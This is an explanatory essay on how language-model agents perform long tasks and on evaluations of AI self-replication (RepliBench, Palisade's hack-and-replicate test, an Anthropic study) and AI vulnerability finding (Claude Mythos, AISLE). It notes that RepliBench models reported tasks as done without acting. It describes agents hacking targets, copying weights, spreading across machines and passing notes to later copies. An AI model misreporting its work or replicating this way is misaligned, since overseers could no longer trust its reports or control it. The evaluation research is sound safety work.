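A plan helps only if the model following it can carry out the steps. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had to add seven-digit numbers. One plan used operations the researchers had trained it on, such as six-digit addition. Another included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, which the model could not do reliably, and following that plan worked worse than asking for the answer directly. The researchers supplied both plans and explicitly left aside how an agent would find one.

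Each call in the million-step experiment had a very narrow assignment, but all the calls went to the same general-purpose model. The result is strong evidence that a small general-purpose model can be made reliable at known steps, but not that a specialist model can.

### A shorter puzzle with harder moves

Pushkin and Abbé tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping in *LEAD*, a March 2026 paper from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple. The puzzle has equal numbers of red and blue pieces facing each other in a row, with one empty square between them. The two colours have to change sides by sliding into the empty square or jumping over a piece of the other colour. With 13 pieces on each side, this takes only 195 moves. Pushkin and Abbé again put the strategy in the prompt and called the model once per move.

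Most moves were easy, but a few were very hard. With 12 or more pieces per side, OpenAI's o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time, so voting made errors on those moves more likely. The model usually chose the correct move in these cases but then miscopied the board. For example, when a red piece joined a long row of red pieces, the model wrote the row with one piece too few.

The next call received this shortened board and had no earlier board to compare it with. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck". Isolating each call keeps out confusing material, but also any evidence that something has gone wrong.

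Their remedy, LEAD, shows the model a little more of the game. For each move it works as follows:

1. The system asks for several independent answers, usually as many as there are pieces on each side. If they all agree, it makes the move.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model to play eight moves ahead, both from the current board and from the one before it.
3. It discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made.
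4. It counts what the remaining continuations propose for the disputed move, and goes on until one proposal leads by three.

A model can do better on a hard move if it starts a little earlier. With 15 pieces per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started from that position, and every time when it started two moves earlier. The table shows the share of puzzles each method solved.

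| Model | Pieces per side | Moves | Voting on single moves | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2's results with simple voting jump between failure and near-perfect success as the puzzle gets longer. Compounding random errors would produce a steady decline, so the number of steps matters less here than whether the puzzle contains a step the model consistently gets wrong. LEAD was not always better than simple voting. A Qwen model solved the 14-piece puzzle every time with simple voting and 84% of the time with LEAD.

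The extra reliability takes many more tokens. For o4-mini with 13 pieces per side, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per puzzle, against 1.5 million for simple voting. GPT-5.2 with 17 pieces needed 43.5 million, against 2.1 million, because Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial answers to 70. LEAD looks ahead only when the copies disagree, and with only 17 answers they would too often have agreed on a wrong one. LEAD also never takes back a move, so it can't recover from a mistake it fails to prevent.

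A programmer could have fixed much of this more easily. The model was bad at copying long rows of identical pieces, which ordinary code does perfectly, but Pushkin and Abbé barred outside tools to study the models' own abilities. They suspect that numbering the pieces would help too. This is encouraging for the specialist view, as long as someone has studied the failures before the system has to work alone.

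### From the puzzle to the dental firm

Parts of an intrusion resemble the Tower of Hanoi. For example, checking each machine on a list for one known flaw is repetitive, and someone can write down in advance what a correct result looks like. A small model with enough votes could do this very reliably, although an ordinary program might cost less.

The empty server is different because if an attacker asked 100 copies of a model what to do next, all of them would see the same empty database, and none would know that the firm had moved its records to a supplier. They might all agree to search again. Looking eight moves ahead would not help much, because a model can predict how a puzzle board will look after a move, but not what it will find on a machine it has never seen. Counting the votes is also harder, since two differently worded commands may do the same thing. Meyerson and colleagues suggest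 using a language model to judge whether answers are equivalent, which adds another step that can fail.

In another respect, an intrusion is easier than the puzzle, because the attacker can usually try again. If a complete attempt succeeds 37% of the time, five independent attempts give a 90% chance that at least one will work. This is one reason to worry about a worm whose copies can keep trying. But the calculation fails if the same unforeseen obstacle stops every attempt, because the attempts, like votes that share an error, are then not independent.

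Real agents repair some of their mistakes but miss many others. *MASIF* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, found that the agent responsible for a local error corrected it in the same turn or the next in 20.3% of cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and that no agent acted on it in 88% of those runs. At the dental firm, the evidence might be the supplier's invoice, in a folder the agent had already listed while looking for passwords.

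## Autonomous replication tested in parts and as a whole

In 2023, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, made recovery from failure part of its definition of a dangerous ability. The team has since become the independent evaluator METR. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

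- earn an income, perhaps from freelance jobs or from cybercrime
- obtain more computing power with that money or with other resources
- install its own weights (the model's parameters) and harness on new systems, and improve itself
- notice that a strategy is failing and adopt another

The last item excludes a system that copies itself only while everything goes to plan, though such a system could still do plenty of damage. The definition does not require a system to steal its own weights from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody else leaked or stole the weights.

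### Twelve tasks in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to obtain a student's university login with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to this, and a researcher intercepted the messages. They thought that an agent able to replicate and adapt in the real world would solve most or all of the tasks.

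The best agent completed four tasks, and no agent completed any of the other eight. The agents often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but consistently failed to get past difficulties in the complex tasks.

In the email task, one agent delegated the research to a sub-agent, a second copy of the model that starts with an empty memory, but did not mention that the student was at Harvard. The sub-agent researched someone else with the same name, and the first agent wrote an email personalised to that person. After more than a hundred actions, the run ended with the agent repeatedly clicking the wrong element of a sign-up page. Agents also left out passwords when they delegated work, although the other copy could not see them.

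These results fit the generalist view, at least for models of that time. But Kinniment and colleagues warned that they could not rule out replication by the next generation of models, or by existing ones after fine-tuning. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, although this training was not aimed at replication.

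### RepliBench and its four parts

Two years later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) split the problem up more systematically. Its benchmark *RepliBench*, from April 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 families (AISI's announcement also gives the number of tasks as 65). AISI designed it by adapting fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to the component failures that could cause it. AISI started with an AI system spreading across the internet and worked backwards to the four abilities it would need.

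| Part | Example of a task | Results in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider | Good at using providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency; complete failure at identity checks |
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server past security measures | Trouble with the more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto compute | Install a working copy on another machine, which must then do the same | Weak |
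| Persistence | Set up a system for controlling a network of machines | Weak, especially at building robust deployments from scratch |

AISI tested seven frontier models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. A model passed a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds in only 6.7% of independent attempts would pass half the time. If replication took four steps of this difficulty, with one try at each, it would work about once in 50,000 attempts. With ten tries at each step, it would work once in 16. The chance of replication therefore depends heavily on whether the system can tell that a step has failed and repeat it without raising an alarm.

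Some of the failures had little to do with ability. Models reported tasks as finished without taking any action, refused to continue after identifying the environment as simulated, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. An attacker who removed these behaviors by fine-tuning might get better results than AISI did.

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model from early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and still struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

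### From the parts to the whole

AISI tested the parts separately to gather evidence of inability. If replication requires all four parts, a system that cannot do one of them cannot replicate. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this kind of reasoning an "inability argument". In its version, testers list the ways a system could cause a disaster, design "proxy tasks" that any system capable of the disaster should manage, and find that the system fails them even after fine-tuning. The argument holds only if fine-tuning brings out what the system can do, the system does not become more capable after release, and the testers are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people who might use those strategies.

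AISI says that a system that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate, but it does not claim that a system that can do them all will succeed in replicating.

When every part of a task is necessary, the whole cannot succeed more often than its weakest part. If three parts succeed 90% of the time and a fourth never does, the average is 68% but the whole never succeeds, so a high average score can hide a part that blocks the whole task. Suppose instead that all four parts succeed 60% of the time. The whole then succeeds 60% of the time if the same runs succeed at every part, 13% of the time if failures are independent, and never if every run fails at some part. These figures assume that a system does as well in the middle of a long run as in a separate test, where somebody has prepared everything it needs.

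An AI system that fails one part of the task may still be able to replicate, because a part that is necessary on one route may be irrelevant on another. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the inability argument to hacking, recommends listing "defeaters", the reasons why a claim might not follow from the evidence for it. A route around the failed part is a defeater in this sense. For example, a system that takes over other people's computers does not have to pass a cloud provider's identity check, and an open-weight model does not have to break out of its developer's servers, since anyone can download it.

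Specialists create a further problem because an inability argument covers only the system that the testers examined, and two systems that each lack a required capability may have all the required capabilities between them. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this for goals that require several capabilities at once, and a simple example is enough for the proof. If a goal requires both breaking into a machine and installing software on it, a model that can only break in and a model that can only install will each fall short, but the pair has both abilities. Someone who ran RepliBench on five specialists one at a time could therefore get five reassuring results from a dangerous set. The proof does not settle the joining claim, because a set of models can have all the abilities without using them together.

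The four-way split also omits adaptation, which Kinniment and colleagues included in their definition, although an agent may have to work around errors within a task. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) treats adaptation as a separate, higher level of autonomy. On its scale, agents reach the third level when they can survive by creating copies faster than defenders remove them, and the fourth when they can also change their strategies, tools and code as their surroundings change. The split also has no score for the handover from one part to the next. AISI points out that a system in the real world would have to complete the steps in sequence and undetected.

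### Palisade's end-to-end test

In May 2026, the US group Palisade Research tested hacking and copying together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with two simulated machines, a host that held the agent and a target that ran a web application. The researchers planted one easy flaw in each application, drawn from four common kinds, and did not tell the agent what it was. They also stored login details for the whole target machine inside the application, and exploiting the flaw exposed them.

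The agent then had to take control of the target, transfer a model's weights and the harness, start the copy and check that it answered requests. A run counted as a success if the copy answered.

The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. One agent did the hacking, then launched a sub-agent running on the same model to do the copying. Air and colleagues split the work this way because a single agent would have run out of room in its context window. The closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic did everything in one session, but they installed Qwen3.5-122B because the weights of GPT and Claude are not publicly available to transfer (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). The closed models' results therefore measure the ability to break in and install a model, not literal self-replication. A copy made by Claude would also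 continue the attack with Qwen's abilities, not Claude's.

Air and colleagues used only general-purpose models and did not fine-tune any of them for replication. The table excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
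| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 94% | 33% |

Refusals were common in some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target, so its success rate was 7% if refusals count as failures. But the refusals were inconsistent, and an attacker can remove them from an open-weight model by fine-tuning.

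Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could replicate further. They saved a target machine after a successful run and used it as the host for an attack on the next target, which had a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% against the first target to 9% against the second and 6% against the third.

In a longer test without saved machines, Qwen3.6-27B started on a computer in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with one prompt and no human intervention. Air and colleagues report this completed chain but not how often such attempts succeed. If each step succeeded a third of the time, as in the simpler test, about 4% of attempts would complete three steps in a row.

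Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 each succeeded in a third of their runs, but this tie is weak evidence that they are equally capable. With so few runs, the true rate for either could lie anywhere between about 20% and 50%. GPT-5.4 also had to install a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights take up 119 gigabytes, while Qwen3.6-27B copied its own smaller files. The result does show that a freely available model of moderate size can complete the whole sequence against an easy target.

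### Where the runs broke down

GPT-5 took control of the target in 45 of 47 runs, so it would have scored nearly full marks on a test of hacking alone, but it never produced a working copy. It transferred the weights in 20 runs but could not get the model running in any of them. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were almost equally good at breaking in. Their final scores were 6% and 81%, and almost all of that difference came from the steps after the break-in.

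Qwen3.5-122B lost the most runs at the handover to a sub-agent. It took control in 30 runs but launched a sub-agent in only 15 of them, although the prompt told it not to stop before doing so. Of the 15 sub-agents, 12 found the model's files and 9 copied them, and all 9 copies worked. Qwen3.6-27B took control in 28 runs and launched a sub-agent in 27. The smaller model did better overall because it was much better at handing over, though slightly worse at breaking in. The two models used different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference. But Qwen3.6-35B, which used the same harness as Qwen3.6-27B, launched a sub-agent in only 10 of the 25 runs in which it took control.

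Ordinary code could repair much of this particular join, so the result is weaker evidence against the joining claim than it first appears. A program could launch the sub-agent whenever the first agent obtained working login details. If it had done so in all 30 of Qwen3.5-122B's successful break-ins, and the later steps had gone as well as they did in the other runs, the model would have produced 18 working copies instead of 9, a success rate of 38%. Air and colleagues also expect better harnesses to help at this step.

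They attribute most failures after the launch to overfull working memory and transfers that timed out, and do not regard these as limits of capability. That depends on the definition of capability, since keeping the relevant facts in a limited memory is one of the four jobs, and an agent that starts a huge transfer has to plan for the time it will take. But programmers know these failures well enough to prepare for them.

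In some runs, the agents downloaded the Qwen weights from the Hugging Face platform instead of copying them from the host, though nobody had suggested this. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. A specialist trained only to transfer files between two machines might not look for this alternative, but a developer who read about this experiment could now add it to the plan.

### The security experts' objections

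Outside experts thought the result was less dramatic than it sounded. Jeff Watkins, the chief AI officer of a consultancy, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the agents had performed fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who has built AI systems, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, said that malware has copied itself for decades, though as far as he knew nobody had done it in the wild with a language model running locally. He also noted that the researchers had planted the flaws.

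If the tasks are standard, that supports the specialist view, since narrow models could learn familiar steps. The planted flaws are a stronger objection. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real applications rarely expose login details for the whole machine, and that their targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection. They also gave the agent the address of its target. A real attacker would have to find machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics processors, and Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle. Qwen3.6-27B might steal customer records from a dental supplier's server, for example, but it could not run a copy of itself there without suitable graphics processors.

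The experts also told Live Science that transferring a hundred gigabytes or more across a monitored network would probably attract attention. Air and colleagues answer that companies working with AI routinely move files that large, and that the agents used several transfer methods, which makes the transfers harder to recognise.

The test also did not cover staying on a machine after someone has noticed the intrusion. *SOCK* (2025), an earlier paper that introduces another replication benchmark, criticised such studies for often leaving out persistence and the cost of computing. An outbreak grows if each copy leaves more than one successor on average before somebody removes it. That takes more than three attempts per copy at a success rate of 33%, and about 17 at 6%. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, so if failures take as long, 17 attempts would take between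 9 and 17 hours. Companies typically take 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a security report that Air and colleagues cite.

Low success rates are therefore not very reassuring where there are many suitable targets, unless all the attempts meet the same obstacle. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that relies on such repeated attempts.

Watkins considered self-replication less urgent than ordinary ransomware and stolen passwords. The leading developers have also given it less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic used to list autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI used to track it as a risk that could delay a release. Air and colleagues point out that both companies had stopped doing so by the time of Palisade's test.

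### Smaller copies and inherited notes

Anthropic published its own replication study in October 2026. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from start to finish in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Reuters also reported that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the whole process, though the researchers expected that such models might manage it by the end of the year.

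*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, adds that GLM-5.2 had to spread a model with only 8 billion parameters to eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five runs, and seven in the other. Like the closed models in Palisade's test, GLM-5.2 was installing a model other than itself. The small payload weakens the objection about huge file transfers, but a model with 8 billion parameters might not be able to continue the attack.

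The study also tested installation separately, and the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B got the same small model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. This suggests that a model with 9 billion parameters can do one of the parts of replication that frontier models had difficulty with on RepliBench in 2025, although it did not have to break in first. The researchers also ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 cheap television boxes, but they set this up by hand, and it produced only 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day.

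When each generation of copies passed its debugging notes to the next, the installation success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84%. An obstacle that no developer foresaw has to be solved only once if later copies can read the solution. This favors the specialist view, because a capable model could write the notes and a weaker one might be able to follow them. The first copy to meet an obstacle would still have to solve it without notes from earlier copies.

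### The four jobs in both tests

RepliBench and Palisade's experiment differ most in how much of the joining they left to the model.

| Job | RepliBench | Palisade's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | AISI split replication into parts; the model planned its work within each task | The researchers' prompt set the main stages; the model found the flaw and chose its methods |
| Carrying out each step | A general-purpose frontier model | A general-purpose model, open-weight or closed |
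| Keeping track | The model within a task; nobody between tasks, since each began from a prepared state | The model, which in the open-weight runs also had to pass the login details to its sub-agent |
| Recovering | The model within a task; AISI allowed up to ten fresh attempts | The model within a run; in most chain tests, the researchers started each new stage from a saved success |

Even in Palisade's experiment, people did some of the planning beforehand. They decided that hacking would come first, what the agent should look for and when the sub-agent should take over. A criminal could copy the published prompt, so needing this help would not make an attack much harder to launch. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether the models could have worked out the stages themselves.

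A direct test of the specialist view would keep Palisade's targets but replace the general-purpose model with two specialists, one for breaking in and one for installing, joined by a short program. The first would only need to pass the second an address and a set of login details. On targets this simple, the pair might well do better than Qwen3.5-122B, which failed at this handoff after half of its successful break-ins. It would be more informative to test the pair on targets where the login details work but there is no graphics processor or too little disk space, problems neither specialist was trained to handle.

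## Small models and the software flaws found by Claude Mythos

Palisade's researchers planted the flaws that their agents exploited. A real attacker needs either a known flaw that the victim has not fixed, as at the dental firm, or a flaw that nobody has reported. Finding unreported flaws in heavily inspected software used to take scarce experts, but in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could do it on a large scale.

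In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In almost every case, it worked without human help after an initial request to look for a flaw. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so the paper described only a few. Hired experts checked 198 of the model's flaw reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

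Anthropic's harness was simple. Mythos ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Separate copies of Mythos then examined one file each, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy could run the program to check whether a suspected flaw was real. A final copy reviewed the reports and discarded the unimportant ones.

Others have used two of the flaws as test cases. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. The faulty code copied data from the network into a space that could be too small for it, which let an attacker take complete control of some file servers. The other was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and it let an attacker crash a machine remotely. This one is harder to spot because the crash requires a number to meet two conditions that look contradictory. Both can hold only because very large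 numbers wrap around, like an odometer. Anthropic ran Mythos on OpenBSD a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and this flaw was the most serious of several dozen findings.

Mythos also built working attacks. When given flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since repaired, it produced 181 working attacks, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. Mythos could not turn any of the flaws it found in Linux into a remote attack. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, as one would expect if the generalist view were right.

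### AISLE's tests on isolated code

AISLE, a security firm that sells a competing system, replied within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, objected that Anthropic had presented several different tasks as one ability. He divided the work into scanning a large body of code for places worth examining, detecting flaws there, separating real flaws from false alarms and judging their severity (triage), repairing them, and, in some cases, building an attack. He argued that small models were good enough for much of the detection, and that a firm could run them on all the code instead of hoping that one expensive model would examine the right places. In his view, the system around the model is the hard part to copy.

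To test this, Fort gave eight models the function (a short, named section of a program) that contained the FreeBSD flaw. He told them that it handled login data from the network and asked them to assess its security. Each model got a single call and no tools, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Some of the others were large, including DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. None was a security specialist, and the closest was Codestral, a programming model.

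The models' results varied much more on Fort's other tests. He graded their explanations of the OpenBSD flaw from A to F. He also showed them a short Java program that seems to pass a user's input to a database but discards it, so the correct answer is that nobody can currently exploit the program. After a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD function, Fort tested that too.

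| Model | Explanation of the OpenBSD flaw | Judged the corrected FreeBSD code safe | Judged the harmless Java code safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | 3 of 3 runs | No |
| Kimi K2 | A− | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | 0 of 1 | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | Not tested | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Codestral 2508 | D | 1 of 3 | No |
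| Qwen3 32B | F | 2 of 3 | In 3 of 4 runs |

The models' results varied from task to task, a pattern Fort calls "jagged". GPT-OSS-120b, which uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, fully explained the OpenBSD flaw but misjudged a Java program that a junior analyst should get right. Qwen3 32B correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the faulty OpenBSD code robust. Several expensive models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, also failed on the Java program. However, Fort ran most of that test in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed it.

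### False alarms

The eight-out-of-eight result is less informative once the models are also tested on the corrected code. Of the six models that Fort ran three times, only GPT-OSS-120b was right about the corrected code every time. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw in all three runs, as they had for the faulty code. A program that printed "vulnerable" for any input would have given the same answers, so these three models' reports of the FreeBSD flaw are very weak evidence that they could detect it.

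The voting that made GPT-4.1 mini reliable in the million-step puzzle would not help here, because these models were wrong more often than right. Their wrong answers usually relied on the same false claim, that a length could be negative and so pass the new check. In FreeBSD, that length cannot be negative.

False alarms matter more as a search gets larger, because most code does not contain the flaw. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. A model that raised a false alarm on 1% of them would produce 350 false reports, which somebody would have to separate from the few real ones. The error rate on the corrected function was far higher than 1%, but that function is an unusually hard case because it differs from a dangerous one by a single check.

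False alarms hurt defenders most because volunteers maintain much of the software in question. An attacker can test every report on his own copy of the program and needs only one to be real. But testing a report means building something that triggers the flaw, which takes more skill than suspecting that the flaw exists.

### The attack that small models did not reproduce

Building the FreeBSD attack involved a problem of space. The attack was several times too large to fit through the flaw in one go. Mythos solved this by using the same flaw repeatedly, delivering the attack in pieces over several requests and setting it off with the last one. (Carlini and colleagues count six requests, while Fort writes of 15.)

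Fort explained the space problem to his models and asked how they would solve it. None thought of sending the attack in pieces. Several proposed other solutions, such as a much smaller attack or fetching the rest of the material from elsewhere in the machine. Fort considers DeepSeek R1's idea arguably more practical than what Mythos did. But he never tested any of these solutions, and he acknowledges that DeepSeek's might fail in its details. He expects the gap with Mythos would narrow if the models had tools and could experiment.

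The question also gave the models help that Mythos did not get. Fort told them which of FreeBSD's usual defences were missing, and then that the attack would not fit. Mythos had to discover these facts for itself and then respond to them. Recovery involves both steps, and in Fort's test a person had already done the first. According to Carlini and colleagues, an outside firm had got Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

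Other results also suggest that models differ more in their ability to build attacks than in their ability to detect flaws. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, a 2026 essay by a former penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to test them), cites a benchmark of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Mythos took full control in 16 to 18 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one or two, although the two models had similar results on a cyber range.

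A model that can build attacks is also better at triage. In Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), the founder of another code-security company argues that a working attack proves that a flaw is real, so a model that can produce one can discard its own false alarms. He regards this as the main advance in Mythos. If he is right, finding flaws and building attacks are harder to separate than Fort's division suggests. A system that stops at detection avoids the hardest task but loses the best check on the flaws it reports. Ordinary software can supply part of that check. When Anthropic used a program that detects memory errors as they happen, all 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox turned out to be real. A person or program still has to write the input that triggers the error.

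### How much work the isolation did

Critics replied that choosing which function to examine was most of the work. The essay compares Fort's request to asking someone to find the typo in one paragraph, when Mythos had to proofread the whole book. Fort's question about OpenBSD also told the models to consider how certain comparisons behave when numbers wrap around, which is the least obvious part of that flaw. Fort had already acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous scan. He responded that a well-designed harness, like Anthropic's own, narrows the search before querying the model.

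Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much the narrowing matters. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, gave five models first the entire file and then only the faulty function, and asked them to find the vulnerability, which it did not describe. It ran each combination eight times. Three were frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep used DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus as its open-source examples.

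On the FreeBSD flaw, the three frontier models and Qwen named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 32 runs when given the whole file, but identified the flaw in 31 of 32 when given only the function. DeepSeek never named the right function when given the whole file and did badly even with the function alone, though Semgrep's score tables show a few successes for it that are missing from the accompanying text.

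The OpenBSD flaw was harder to find. Given the whole file, Qwen ranked the flawed function first in one run and listed it as a lesser finding in the other seven. No other model ever ranked it first, and Opus 4.6 missed it in all eight runs. Given only that function, Opus and Qwen each explained the flaw completely once and usually gave two of the explanation's three parts. Gemini missed the flaw every time, and DeepSeek described it correctly in one run before concluding that the code was safe.

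These numbers support the critics' point that searching is difficult, since frontier models that easily recognised a flaw in isolation usually missed it when given the rest of the file. They also support Fort, because ordinary code can cut a file into functions. Semgrep itself recommends using conventional software to select suspicious places and a language model to examine them.

The essay also concludes that other current models cannot discover the two flaws under conditions like those of Mythos. Eight runs are too few to establish that. A model that finds a flaw in 1% of runs has a 92% chance of missing it in all eight. Anthropic, by comparison, made a thousand runs over OpenBSD. Semgrep's scoring was also strict. When given the whole file, Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but only after naming something else first. Neither Semgrep nor Fort could run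 Mythos on the same test.

### AISLE scans a whole kernel

Fort's next experiment, in *System Over Model* (2026), removed the isolation. His team wrote a program of about 1,700 lines that sends every file in a project through the same three stages:

1. A model writes a briefing on the file, covering what it does and where data from outside enters.
2. A second call uses the briefing and a prompt about common kinds of flaw to look for problems.
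3. Further calls question each finding over several rounds, with the ability to search the rest of the code, and a last call makes the decision.

The models never ran the code or chose what to look at next. Every stage of the main scan used GPT-5.4 nano, then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model.

Before the scan, Fort tested six models on the file with the FreeBSD flaw. Three of them had also taken part in his earlier test, so the effect of the harness is visible:

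| Model | Found the flaw: function alone | Found the flaw: whole file in the harness | Passed the corrected code: function alone | Passed the corrected code: whole file in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The harness made GPT-OSS-20b far less prone to false alarms but led to one missed detection. The score for corrected code covers only this flaw, though, so a run could apparently pass while raising false alarms about other parts of the file.

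The scan of the full FreeBSD kernel took ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic triage, but many of them were wrong. Fort's team ranked them by confidence and had people and coding assistants review the top 30 to 40. Several were real, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. FreeBSD's maintainer for the affected file-sharing code confirmed another bug. All of this, plus a scan of OpenBSD and the tests, cost under $100 in model fees.

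So a very cheap model can find new flaws in a kernel without anybody pointing it to the right function. But people, helped by stronger models, did the final triage, and Fort reports no rediscovery of the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos found. According to the essay, the prompt works as a checklist of common mistakes, which includes the FreeBSD flaw, whereas finding the OpenBSD flaw takes several steps of reasoning. Fort's simple scanner was also limited on OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. It reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's commercial system had found there.

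Fort later gave a fuller reply in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, where he could cite new discoveries instead of reconstructed cases. AISLE had found three publicly confirmed flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic's search there, the same number publicly credited to Anthropic. In the April 2026 release of OpenSSL, AISLE was credited with finding five flaws, and Anthropic with finding one of the same five. A Mythos scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reported five "confirmed" flaws, of which curl's maintainers accepted one. In a forum comment, Fort added that AISLE then found six more in curl, and disclosed his interest as the company's founder. He claims that AISLE matches Mythos only at finding flaws, and explicitly excludes writing attacks from that claim.

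Public credits are a fair test of whether a system finds real flaws, since maintainers confirm them. But they don't show how hard each company searched, and most of Anthropic's findings were still secret in April, so they are a poor way to rank two systems. Firefox is a counterexample to curl, since Mozilla attributed 271 of the 423 security bugs it fixed that month to Mythos, according to the essay. AISLE's commercial system also uses a range of models, some fine-tuned, so its record shows what a good harness can do without Mythos rather than what a small model can do.

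### Later tests

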